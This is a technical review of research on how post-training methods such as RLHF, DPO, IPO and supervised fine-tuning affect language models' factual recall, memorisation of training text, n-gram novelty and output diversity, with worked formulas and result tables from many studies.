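Recent models have little room left to improve on the older tests of factual recall. Ma and Hewitt measured 90.8 per cent on TriviaQA for GPT-5.2. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) provides a harder set of questions for the same purpose.

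### The alignment tax and other mixed results

Researchers call the loss of existing abilities during preference tuning an alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured it on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small early model. They repeatedly had the model write several answers to each prompt, then trained it on the answer a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering improved and then declined.

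None of these tests measures closed-book recall. In reading comprehension, the model has the relevant passage in its prompt. The researchers also scored its answers with F1, which penalizes extra words, so wordier answers could account for some of the fall.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tuned two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on prompts from UltraFeedback, using DPO and their own variant, TR-DPO. TR-DPO updates the reference model during training, either a little at each step or by replacing it at intervals. The researchers tested the models on trivia questions, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and the harder MMLU-Pro. The table shows scores in per cent, with both versions of TR-DPO in the last column.

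| Starting model | Test | Before | DPO | TR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Base | TriviaQA | 71.3 | 74.2 | 74.0, 73.4 |
| | MMLU | 66.7 | 69.6 | 70.5, 69.9 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 34.6 | 34.1 | 35.1, 35.1 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | TriviaQA | 75.2 | 77.7 | 78.0, 77.2 |
| | MMLU | 74.6 | 74.4 | 75.5, 75.0 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 44.9 | 39.5 | 40.0, 38.4 |

TriviaQA scores rose in every run, so tuning on general preferences doesn't have to reduce them. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the rise to better instruction following, so the models may not have recalled more facts. MMLU also held steady or improved. The clear drop was on MMLU-Pro, where the Instruct model lost about 5 points with DPO.

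The benchmark uses a small sample of questions from each test, so some of the changes are hard to interpret. The MMLU-Pro scores are consistent with a sample of 185 questions, in which case the number of correct answers would have fallen from 83 to 73 with DPO. Because scores also fell on two other tests, GPQA and WinoGrande, the researchers suggest that tuning may reduce specialised factual recall. But all the scores on those two tests are multiples of 25 per cent, which suggests that each used four questions and that one wrong answer would lower the score by 25 points.

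A model's test score can also fall because later training undoes what it learned about how to answer the test. In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on eight sets of common-sense questions, then on general instructions and preferences, and tested it on the common-sense questions again. Average accuracy went from 85.0 per cent to 83.8 with DPO and 85.1 with IPO, but to 70.5 with SimPO, which uses no reference model.

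On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 74.2 to 33.6 per cent with SimPO. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent, so lost knowledge can't fully explain the drop. The researchers noticed that some tuned models gave the text of an option when the test required its label, or replied that they didn't know. A judge that accepted any clear answer would probably have found a smaller drop.

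### Diversity in these experiments

Yang and colleagues, Ma and Hewitt, and Zhang and colleagues report no measure of open-ended diversity in their reinforcement learning experiments. Training for recall should, by design, make repeated answers to a factual question more alike, because it concentrates probability on the correct one. Nobody has shown whether the same models also write more similar stories or suggest fewer ideas after this training. Sampling open-ended answers from the models before and after training would be an easy way to find out.

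Two of the preference-tuning studies measured diversity, but not in the runs they tested for knowledge. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured how much the wording of different outputs overlapped in Pythia 2.8B, a smaller model tuned on dialogue. Outputs became less varied when a smaller β let the model move further from its starting point. Shi and colleagues found the opposite, with lower-likelihood models producing more varied wording.

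Yang, Jia and colleagues measured diversity in Llama-3-8B's outputs using distinct n-grams. All the existing methods they compared clearly reduced diversity, except IPO. IPO also preserved accuracy on the common-sense questions, but the diversity and accuracy results came from separate training runs, and the questions test common sense more than recall of specific facts.

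## How copying from training text is measured

Verbatim memorisation has to be tested separately, because a closed-book score counts correct facts in any wording. Researchers can prompt a model with the start of a training example and check whether it completes the rest, or they can let it write freely and search a large body of text for the phrases it produces. In one set of experiments, models trained with IPO copied far more of their preference data than models trained with reinforcement learning. Results conflict on whether tuned models reuse more existing phrases than base models when writing freely.

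### Why a question-answering score can't stand in

Trivia answers are too short to show whether a model is copying its training text. A model could learn that Dakar is in Senegal from thousands of documents without being able to continue any of them. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) left out any text shorter than 10 tokens because a model can often guess text that short. That rule would remove most trivia answers.

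A model can also copy text that no trivia question covers. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) found that Pythia-12B, an open model, reproduced a 64-token passage from a standard software licence. The passage occurs about 45,000 times in the model's training data.

The two kinds of test also often concern different data. Trivia questions test recall of facts from pretraining, whereas Pappu and colleagues studied whether a model would repeat its tuning examples, which may contain users' private text.

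### Extraction and edit distance

In prefix-prompted extraction, the tester splits a training example in two, gives the model the first part and compares the model's output with the second part, called the target. Pappu and colleagues tested models that fill gaps in code, so their prompts could also include the code after the gap. The models generated 64 tokens with greedy decoding.

A copy with one changed character is still a copy, so the researchers allowed small differences. They used edit distance, with each inserted, deleted or replaced character as one edit, and divided it by length:

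**Normalised edit distance = edits needed / length of the longer text**

Identical texts have a distance of 0, and the maximum is 1. A distance of up to 0.1 counted as a match. One target was this line of Python, which has 45 characters:

`public_key.set_public_key_id("EC Public Key")`

If a model writes "RSA" instead of "EC", the change takes three edits. The longer text has 46 characters, so the distance is 3/46, or about 0.07, and the line still counts as a match.

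One model reproduced the line exactly but then wrote several more, which raised the distance to 0.82. To avoid missing such copies, the researchers slid a window of the target's length along the output and took the lowest distance, which was 0 in this case. The adjustment matters when comparing training stages because their models tended to write more after RLHF.

### Counterfactual memorisation and the control model

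A model can match a training example without having remembered it. For example, any competent model will close the bracket after `range(10`. Counterfactual memorisation therefore requires that the model trained on the example reproduces the target and that a control model trained on the same data without that example doesn't.

| Model trained on the example | Control model | Memorised? |
|---|---|---|
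| Writes the line exactly | Writes `print(public_key)` | Yes |
| Writes "RSA" for "EC" | Writes `print(public_key)` | Yes |
| Writes the line exactly | Writes the line exactly | No |
| Writes `print(public_key)` | Writes `print(public_key)` | No |

In the third row, the line was predictable without the example. Pappu and colleagues also excluded targets that closely resembled something in the prompt, since a model could copy those from the prompt itself.

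Training a separate control for every example would take too much compute, so the study used a looser test, with one fixed control that was trained on none of the tested examples. Suppose 20 programs contain the same line. A model trained on 19 of them would probably write it in the twentieth, so the strict definition wouldn't count that line as memorised. The fixed control was trained on none of the 20, so the looser test may count it. Some of the measured copying could therefore come from patterns common across the dataset.

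### Copying after reinforcement learning and IPO

For the main experiments, Google's Gemini Ultra wrote 6,554 short programs, mostly about cryptography. In roughly 3,500 of them, the target was a randomly chosen line. The rest opened a file, and in half of those the researchers replaced the file's path with one of 100 invented paths, some containing a person's name. Each invented path appeared about 15 times.

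They used the programs to fine-tune a model directly, to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, and to train a model with IPO.

| Training | Model | Lines of code copied | Invented paths copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

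The first two rows are good evidence that training through a reward model greatly reduces copying. This is because the language model is given the prompts but not the targets, and learns about the targets only through a score.

The evidence that IPO causes copying is weaker. The Gemma models differ from Gemini Nano-1, which had extra training on 14 billion tokens of code, and the researchers used the untuned Gemma models as controls. For the invented paths, IPO copied almost as little as reinforcement learning did. Its high rate for lines of code is a little surprising, since IPO often makes preferred answers less likely (likelihood displacement). Pappu and colleagues compared the models' output with the targets and didn't track likelihood, so it isn't clear whether this happened in these runs.

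Reinforcement learning can also make a model memorise its prompts, but fewer than 0.5 per cent of prompts met the test after 70 passes through the data. The rate stayed below 1 per cent with a larger model and other datasets. A model with a low copying rate can still give useless answers. In one run with a very weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, the model answered everything with "#", probably because 40 to 50 per cent of the lines in the programs were comments, which start with that character.

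Text that a model has memorised can survive reinforcement learning. One model memorised 319 lines during fine-tuning, and 43 to 47 per cent of them remained memorised after reinforcement learning on other data. This is slightly less than half, although the paper's abstract describes it as the majority. The model copied 54.8 per cent of the invented paths before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it copied 54.8 per cent with the strongest penalty, 46.8 per cent with a weaker one and 12.6 per cent with the weakest.

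This resembles the drift explanation for factual recall, in which a model that changes less retains more of the facts it learned. Drift may erase both copied text and facts, but Pappu and colleagues didn't test factual recall.

### Later tests of memorised tuning data

*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with reinforcement learning on the same model, Mistral-7B, which removes one weakness of the comparison with IPO. It used a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given answer was in the training data. The attack divides the answer's probability under the tuned model by its probability under a reference model. The attack's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen training answer as more likely to be training data than an answer from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

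For preferred answers to programming questions, the score was 0.80 after DPO and 0.52 after reinforcement learning. When the attack used both answers in a pair, the scores were 0.93 after DPO and 0.52 after reinforcement learning. On an easier task, writing positive film reviews, the scores for pairs were only 0.56 and 0.51. These results support the view that direct alignment leaves stronger traces of its training pairs, at least on some tasks. But the attacker must already have the answer, so a high score doesn't show that the model would produce the answer on its own.

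*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same attack on a DPO-trained model. It also measures the log-likelihood of canaries, which are made-up sequences that researchers plant in training data. The log-likelihood can change slightly without affecting the model's output, so it isn't a direct measure of copying either.

Models can also copy text they saw during reinforcement learning. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave models only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let them continue. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. Training had raised the probability the model assigned to some questions from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The researchers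 don't report what share of the questions the model copied, so this result is compatible with the low rates in Pappu and colleagues' work.

Barbero and colleagues also argue that edit distance misses most of the copying, and they estimate that string matching would have undercounted the extractable data at least tenfold. In one example, the model OLMo 2 reproduced a multiple-choice mathematics question from its fine-tuning data but changed the incorrect answer options. The similarity was 0.70 by edit distance, too low to count as a copy, but 0.99 by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Embeddings can overcount copying, because a model might write a standard type of question without having memorised a particular one. A control model would help to distinguish memorisation from this kind of resemblance.

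### Novelty against a training corpus

Extraction starts from chosen training examples. To find out how much a model copies in its ordinary writing, researchers search for its phrases in a corpus, a large collection of texts. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, did this with a set of tests called RAVEN. One measure was n-gram novelty:

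**n-gram novelty = n-grams in the output that don't occur in the corpus / all n-grams in the output**

Merrill and colleagues illustrate n-gram novelty by treating each letter as a token. Suppose the training corpus contains only "hello" and "world", and the model writes "lloyd". Only one of its five letters, "y", is new. Two of the four pairs are new ("oy" and "yd"), as are two of the three triples and both four-letter sequences. Longer sequences are more likely to be new, so a novelty score means little unless the sequence length, n, is reported with it.

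McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-2 and three smaller models. Compared with human writing, the models used fewer short sequences that were new, meaning absent from the training text, but more new sequences longer than about six words. GPT-2 did occasionally reproduce passages of more than 1,000 words, though. Merrill and colleagues found the reverse pattern in Pythia-12B, whose training corpus has 334 billion tokens. Of the two-token sequences the model generated, 8 per cent were new, compared with 5 per cent in human text. For ten-token sequences, the figures were 93 per cent for the model and 98 per cent for human text.

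Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger model and corpus may explain the difference. The two studies also compared their models with different kinds of human text. McCoy and colleagues used held-out text from each model's own dataset. Merrill and colleagues used human writing from after the cut-off date of Pythia's dataset, because 13.6 per cent of the held-out documents in that dataset shared a passage of at least 100 tokens with the training text.

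Decoding settings affected copying more than whether the model or a person wrote the text. Setting the temperature to 0.5 reduced the share of Pythia-12B's ten-token sequences that were absent from its training text from 93 to 71 per cent. A comparison of copying before and after preference tuning would therefore need to use the same decoding settings for both versions of the model, and probably test more than one temperature.

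### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, measured how much of a text someone could assemble from existing web text. For a minimum length L, they calculate the share of words that aren't part of any matching phrase of L words or more. They call this L-uniqueness and add it up over a range of lengths:

**Creativity Index = sum of the L-uniqueness values**

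Suppose a ten-word sentence opens with a six-word phrase from the web and has no other match of five words or more. At L = 5 and L = 6, four of the ten words are unique, so the value at each length is 0.4. At L = 7 there is no match, so the value is 1. The index over these three lengths is their sum, 1.8.

One study compared three base models with their tuned versions by checking their continuations of novels for matches in a corpus of 900 million web documents. Tuning lowered the index by an average of 30.1 per cent when only exact matches counted, and by 8.9 per cent when close paraphrases counted too. The smaller fall suggests that much of the change was a move towards stock wording, and that base models express familiar content in less familiar phrases.

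Lu and colleagues attribute the fall to RLHF, but comparing a base model with its final version measures the effect of all post-training. One of their tuned models, OLMo Instruct, was trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Matching phrases don't prove that a model memorised a particular document, since common phrases occur in many places. For models trained on private text, the index may be too high, because the search can't find phrases copied from text outside its corpus.

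### Combining originality with quality

Random words would have very high n-gram novelty. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, therefore combined originality, which is n-gram novelty against the model's own training data, with a quality score from GPT-4o, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

**Novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)**

The score is the harmonic mean of originality and quality, the same type of average used in F1, so it is low if either one is low. A text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores 0.18, while a text with 0.5 for both scores 0.5.

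The researchers gave each model 250 prompts for each of three tasks: finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry, and solving a practical problem with household objects. The table shows results for five-word sequences. They calculated novelty for each output and then averaged it, so the novelty figure doesn't equal the harmonic mean of the two averages beside it.

| Task | Model | Quality | Originality | Novelty |
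|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | OLMo-7B base | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| | OLMo-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Poetry | OLMo-7B base | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| | OLMo-7B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Problem-solving | OLMo-7B base | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| | OLMo-7B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Post-training improved originality and quality on every task. Larger models generally scored higher. Going from OLMo-1B to OLMo-7B mainly improved quality in stories and problem-solving, and originality in poetry. Pythia-12B scored higher than Pythia-6.9B on poetry and problem-solving but wrote lower-quality stories.

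The base models scored below the datasets' reference answers on average. The abstract describes this as a gap between the models and human writing, but AI models wrote the reference stories. OLMo-7B-Instruct scored above the reference answers in poetry and well below them in problem-solving.

The rise in originality conflicts with Lu and colleagues' result, even though both studies included an OLMo model before and after tuning. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the choice of corpus may explain the difference, since they searched the models' training data and Lu and colleagues searched general web text. The prompts also differed. The base models in the 2025 study saw five sample answers before each task, which may have affected their wording. That study included only one base and tuned pair, which is too few to show whether post-training usually makes models more original.

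### Whether readers find novel phrases creative

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested n-gram novelty against the judgement of 26 professional writers. The writers read passages from *New Yorker* fiction and from AI models, and rated short expressions 8,618 times. An expression counted as creative if it made sense by itself, fitted its context and seemed original. The researchers measured its n-gram novelty by how improbable its word sequence was in a training corpus.

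In about 91 per cent of ratings for the most novel quarter of expressions, the rater did not judge the expression creative. A quarter of the expressions judged creative had below-average novelty. One of these was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer praised for showing a narrator's emotional distance, although its word sequence was among the most predictable in the dataset.

The invented sentence "The Swindon office ordered nine beige filing cabinets on Tuesday" contains six five-word sequences. Probably none of them occurs in a training corpus, so its originality would be 1. The line about absence contains three, and if all of them occur in the corpus, its originality is 0. Adding a quality score doesn't help. With a quality of 0.6, the sentence about filing cabinets gets a combined score of 0.75, while the line about absence gets 0 even with perfect quality.

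The 91 per cent figure makes n-gram novelty look like a worse measure of creativity than it is, because creative expressions were rare. Writers judged an expression original in only 7 per cent of all ratings, so even a fairly good measure would pick out many ordinary ones. The odds that a writer would call an expression creative nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in novelty. N-gram novelty is therefore related to creativity, but it can't reliably show whether a particular phrase is creative.

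N-gram novelty may also be less reliable for AI text than for human text. Saakyan and colleagues found that more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context in passages from the open models OLMo and OLMo-2, but found no such effect in the human fiction. For OLMo-2, the odds of fitting fell by about 38 per cent for each standard deviation increase in novelty. A tuning method that raised n-gram novelty could simply be producing more awkward phrases.

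### Novelty and diversity

Novelty measures how much a model's output differs from existing text, while diversity measures how much its outputs differ from each other. McCoy and colleagues point out that a model can have either without the other. Its output is diverse but not novel if it recites a different published poem each time, and novel but not diverse if it writes one new poem and keeps repeating it.

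Lu and colleagues speculate that RLHF made the wording of the models they tested less varied, but a lower Creativity Index doesn't show this. Two tuned models could use equally many stock phrases and get similar scores, even if one repeated the same few and the other drew on thousands. GPT-4's training data extends beyond the web corpus used for the other models, so they searched for matches in text written by other AI models instead. People scored 30.3 per cent higher than GPT-4 on that version, but it measures GPT-4's resemblance to other models more than its copying from training text.

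Memorising tuning data doesn't necessarily make outputs less varied. In Feng and colleagues' experiment on programming questions, the DPO model revealed more about its training pairs than the reinforcement learning model did, yet 52 per cent of its two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 42 per cent for the reinforcement learning model. These percentages aren't corrected for length, so longer answers from the reinforcement learning model could account for some of the gap.

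To check whether Shi and colleagues' lower-likelihood models copied less, researchers would have to search Command R's training text, which Cohere hasn't published. They could instead repeat the training runs on an OLMo model, whose data is public, and measure copying, factual recall and diversity at the same checkpoints.

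## Where diversity is lost in post-training

Post-trained models usually give more similar answers to a repeated prompt than their base models do. The stage that removes the variety differs between models. In the open Olmo 3 family, supervised fine-tuning removed most of it in one line of models, and DPO removed a large further share in another. The variety of the training answers seems to matter at least as much as the training method. Some of the lost variety consisted of bad answers, and tuned models can show more variety than base models when researchers count only good answers.

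### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Kirk and colleagues made an early comparison of the stages in 2023. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and used it to tune LLaMA further with reinforcement learning. They also tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the fine-tuned model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one.

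They measured variety of wording with EAD and variety of meaning with sentence embeddings. They also used a model that classifies whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and counted more contradictions as more diversity.

The model tuned by reinforcement learning had much lower per-input diversity than the fine-tuned one, in both wording and embeddings. Its cross-input diversity was also lower, but by far less. The contradiction measure showed no clear difference. Best-of-16 sampling matched or exceeded the fine-tuned model's cross-input diversity in wording and embeddings, even though it used the same reward model to select answers. The reward model's preferences therefore can't fully explain the loss of diversity across prompts, and the way reinforcement learning changes the parameters must also contribute.

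The result may not extend to longer answers. In initial tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect that their measures are suited to outputs of about one sentence, and that the models tuned with reinforcement learning gave longer answers, which interfered with the comparison.

They also tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, hoping to keep more of its variety. Per-input diversity fell further, and the summaries generally got worse.

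### Semantic entropy

Embeddings give a rough distance between two texts. Semantic entropy instead measures how answers are spread across different meanings. It is calculated by grouping answers that have the same meaning, then applying the entropy formula used earlier for next-token probabilities to the groups' shares of the answers.

Suppose a model writes eight stories, six set in a village, one in a forest and one in a city. Grouped by setting, they have a semantic entropy of 1.06 bits. Eight different settings would give 3 bits. If all eight were set in villages, the entropy would be 0, however much the wording varied.

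Measured diversity depends on how researchers group the answers, since stories that share a setting can have different plots. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to label each story on eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location, the genre and the narrative structure. It calculates the entropy for each attribute and averages the eight values.

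### Diversity among answers of adequate quality

A model that often writes nonsense can score well on any of these measures. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, proposed counting only variety that a user could use:

**Effective semantic diversity = different meanings among valid answers / all answers**

Suppose models A and B each write 32 programs. Model A's output includes 8 programs that run properly, and they do 7 different things. Model B's includes 28 that run properly, and they do 14 different things. Dividing the number of different things by all 32 programs gives model A a score of 0.22 and model B a score of 0.44. Model B scores higher even though half of its working programs are duplicates, compared with one in eight of model A's.

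To test real models this way, the researchers turned 108 competitive programming problems into open-ended tasks. Each task specified only the input, and the model could write any function that accepted it. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs had the same meaning if they returned the same outputs. The researchers also used 100 story prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair.

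The comparison covers Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models at different stages of post-training. The table shows the differences between preference-tuned and supervised fine-tuned models in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Task and training | Diversity ignoring quality | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, DPO | −1.52 | +0.39 |
| Programs, reinforcement learning | −2.29 | +2.49 |
| Stories, DPO | −1.61 | +0.96 |
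| Stories, reinforcement learning | −4.67 | +2.76 |

Every effect changes sign between the columns, although the gain for programs after DPO isn't statistically significant. Base models produced more varied stories than any tuned group when quality was ignored, but had lower effective diversity than any tuned group when quality was counted.

Preference tuning can still make good answers less varied. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the fine-tuned ones. Their overall diversity was higher only because many more of their programs worked. That advantage should shrink as models improve, since a model whose answers are nearly all valid gains little from further filtering.

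When the paper compares two programs, it counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that writes 16 broken programs and 16 copies of one working program therefore scores 0.52 out of 1, while a model that writes 32 copies of the working program scores 0. The score for stories avoids this problem because it multiplies the difference between two stories by the quality of both. That score also favours the preference-tuned models, so the reversal probably doesn't depend on the rule for comparing programs.

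### What maximising a reward does to probabilities

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually aims for a high reward without moving too far from the reference model. Using the earlier notation, with r for the reward:

**Objective = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)**

The model that maximises this objective has a simple form:

**π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)**

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so their relative probability depends only on their probabilities under the reference model and the gap in reward divided by β. If the reference model is equally likely to write two stories, then with β = 0.2 and a reward gap of 1, the tuned model is e⁵, or about 148, times likelier to write the higher-reward story. If these are the only two stories, it writes that one 99.3 per cent of the time.

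| Gap in reward | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4 times likelier | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 22,000 | 12 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 485 million | 148 | 2.7 |

Kirk and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main runs. At this value, a reward gap of 0.1, which may mean nothing to a reader, makes one story about seven times as likely as another. The table shows that a reward model with slightly mistaken preferences can greatly reduce variety. It doesn't predict the outcome for any particular model, because real training stops after a limited number of steps and may never get near the optimum, and reward models differ in scale.

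The optimum can also be more varied than the reference model. If the reference model writes one story 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, a reward 0.44 higher for the rarer one makes the two equally likely at β = 0.2. A weaker penalty therefore lowers diversity when the reward favours common answers and can raise it when the reward favours rare ones. This may partly explain why Kirk and colleagues found less diversity with a stronger penalty and Gorbatovski and colleagues found less with a weaker one, though neither group tested this explanation.

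### A preference for typical text

If several answers are equally good, a perfect reward would leave their relative probabilities unchanged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that real preference data breaks such ties in favour of conventional text. They cite psychological findings that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and they write the reward as:

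**r(x,y) = true quality + α log π₀(y|x)**

A positive α means that annotators favour answers the base model already finds likely. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives:

**π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)**

Among equally good answers, training then raises each probability to a power above 1 and rescales. If α equals β, the power is 2, which has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.5.

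The estimates of α come from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

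It is less certain that this is a bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and a base model may well assign clear writing a higher probability. In that case the annotators were rewarding quality, although the effect on diversity would be much the same. The estimates also use the average log-likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer, so the estimates can't be put directly into the exponent. *Verbalized Sampling* makes a good case that preference data favours typical text, but a weaker one for how much of the lost diversity this explains.

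### What each stage removed in Olmo 3

Developers rarely publish a model at every stage of training, which makes it hard to see where diversity is lost. Olmo 3 is an exception. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested 13 versions of its 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summarisation, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and measured diversity using EAD, embedding distance, contradictions and the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct answers in a set.

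The models form three lines. Think learns to write out its reasoning before answering, while Instruct answers directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the average change in embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
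|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The fine-tuning data may explain the difference between Think and Instruct. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote all of Think's worked examples, so Think learned to imitate a narrow range of answers. Instruct's examples came from a wider set of sources.

Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model. Supervised fine-tuning had sharply reduced Think's semantic diversity, to about 38 per cent of the base model's, and Instruct's own supervised fine-tuning raised diversity to about 62 per cent.

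Instruct's examples also left out written reasoning and added function calls, so the number of sources wasn't the only difference, and the comparison isn't a clean test of data against method. Karouzos and colleagues therefore write that the loss "co-varies" with the data. They suggest that DPO removed little diversity from Think because little was left to remove. Both lines ended with about the same diversity, so broader data seems to have delayed part of the loss without preventing it.

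Reinforcement learning had a small average effect on diversity, but the effect varied by task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37 per cent of the base model's. RL-Zero models kept about 99 per cent of their diversity when rewarded for following instructions, and 88 per cent when rewarded for writing code that ran correctly. However, they solved only 50 to 61 per cent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 93 per cent for Think, and their stories were no better than the base model's.

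The loss can also spread beyond the questions for which a model earns rewards. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that, during reinforcement learning, models gave fewer different answers than the base model even to questions they hadn't yet solved. Those questions had earned no reward, so the narrowing seems to carry over from solved questions to ones where the model still needs to try new answers.

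### How much of the loss was errors

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all answers and among only the correct ones. Any drop in diversity among the correct answers can't come from removing errors.

| Task | Share of the fall that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
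| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

On the two code tasks, tuning therefore mostly removed wrong answers, while on IFEval it mostly made acceptable answers more alike. This split depends on how the researchers measured similarity. When they compared program structure instead of general text embeddings, Think's correct HumanEval solutions also looked rather uniform.

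This method can't divide the loss of diversity on stories and contested questions, because they have no answer key. The Think model lost 78 per cent of its diversity on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and disputed topics. Both Think and Instruct lost 63 per cent on story prompts, although an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

### The effect of response format

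Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning models give uniform answers because their written reasoning leads them to the same conclusion each time. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the Think models had to answer at once. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on geometry problems, but answers were about as similar as before. Stories became slightly more varied. They compared only final answers, so the models may still have reached them in different ways.

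The format around the prompt matters more. Chat models normally receive a request inside a template, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same tasks with the full template and as a bare instruction. The bare instruction gave more varied output in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average distance between completions of short everyday stories was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. When the researchers requested 1,024 random news items with the template, nearly all were about science.

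Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones increased diversity only slightly, and even with the plain words "user" and "assistant", diversity stayed below that of a bare instruction. With the template, next-token entropy was lower early in the answer, so the answer's direction was set sooner. This is probably because the template appeared throughout instruction tuning and now prompts the model to write as it did during that training.

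Some of the extra variety may be of little use, because a model without its template can drift from the task. When Yun and colleagues tuned one model with several formats, using the same format in training and testing mattered for GSM8K and for following precise instructions, but made little difference to knowledge tests such as MMLU. Changing the template may therefore affect variety more than factual accuracy.

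Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't restore lost diversity through inference-time changes alone, but their test supports this only for one such change, switching off written reasoning. The template results suggest that tuned models keep some variety that their usual format suppresses.

### Fit to the tuning data

Springer and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning by itself. They first compared published base models with their instruction-tuned versions, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 series and from 1 to 70 billion in Llama 3. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". Semantic entropy increased with size in the base models but generally decreased with size in the tuned models. Asking the tuned models to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one reply, narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

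Shypula and colleagues found that larger models were somewhat more diverse than smaller ones in the same family. Their diversity score rewards quality, which rises with model size, so the two results can both be true.

The researchers then fine-tuned their own models with different settings, training lengths and amounts of data. Models that gave a higher log-likelihood to held-out tuning data wrote less varied stories, as did models trained on more examples. Shi and colleagues saw a similar relation between the likelihood of preferred answers and varied wording after preference tuning. In this study, the relation appears in the content of the stories, and before preference tuning.

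Their explanation separates what a model decides to write about from how it writes it. Let z stand for the content of an answer, such as its topic, characters and setting:

**P(y|x) = sum over all z of R(z|x) × Q(y|x, z)**

R is the probability that the model chooses particular content, and Q is the probability of the final text given that content. Fine-tuning should improve Q, so that the model answers helpfully and in good form. But it also pulls R towards the tuning data, which covers far fewer topics and situations than the pretraining text. The better the model fits the tuning data, the more closely its choice of content matches that narrow range.

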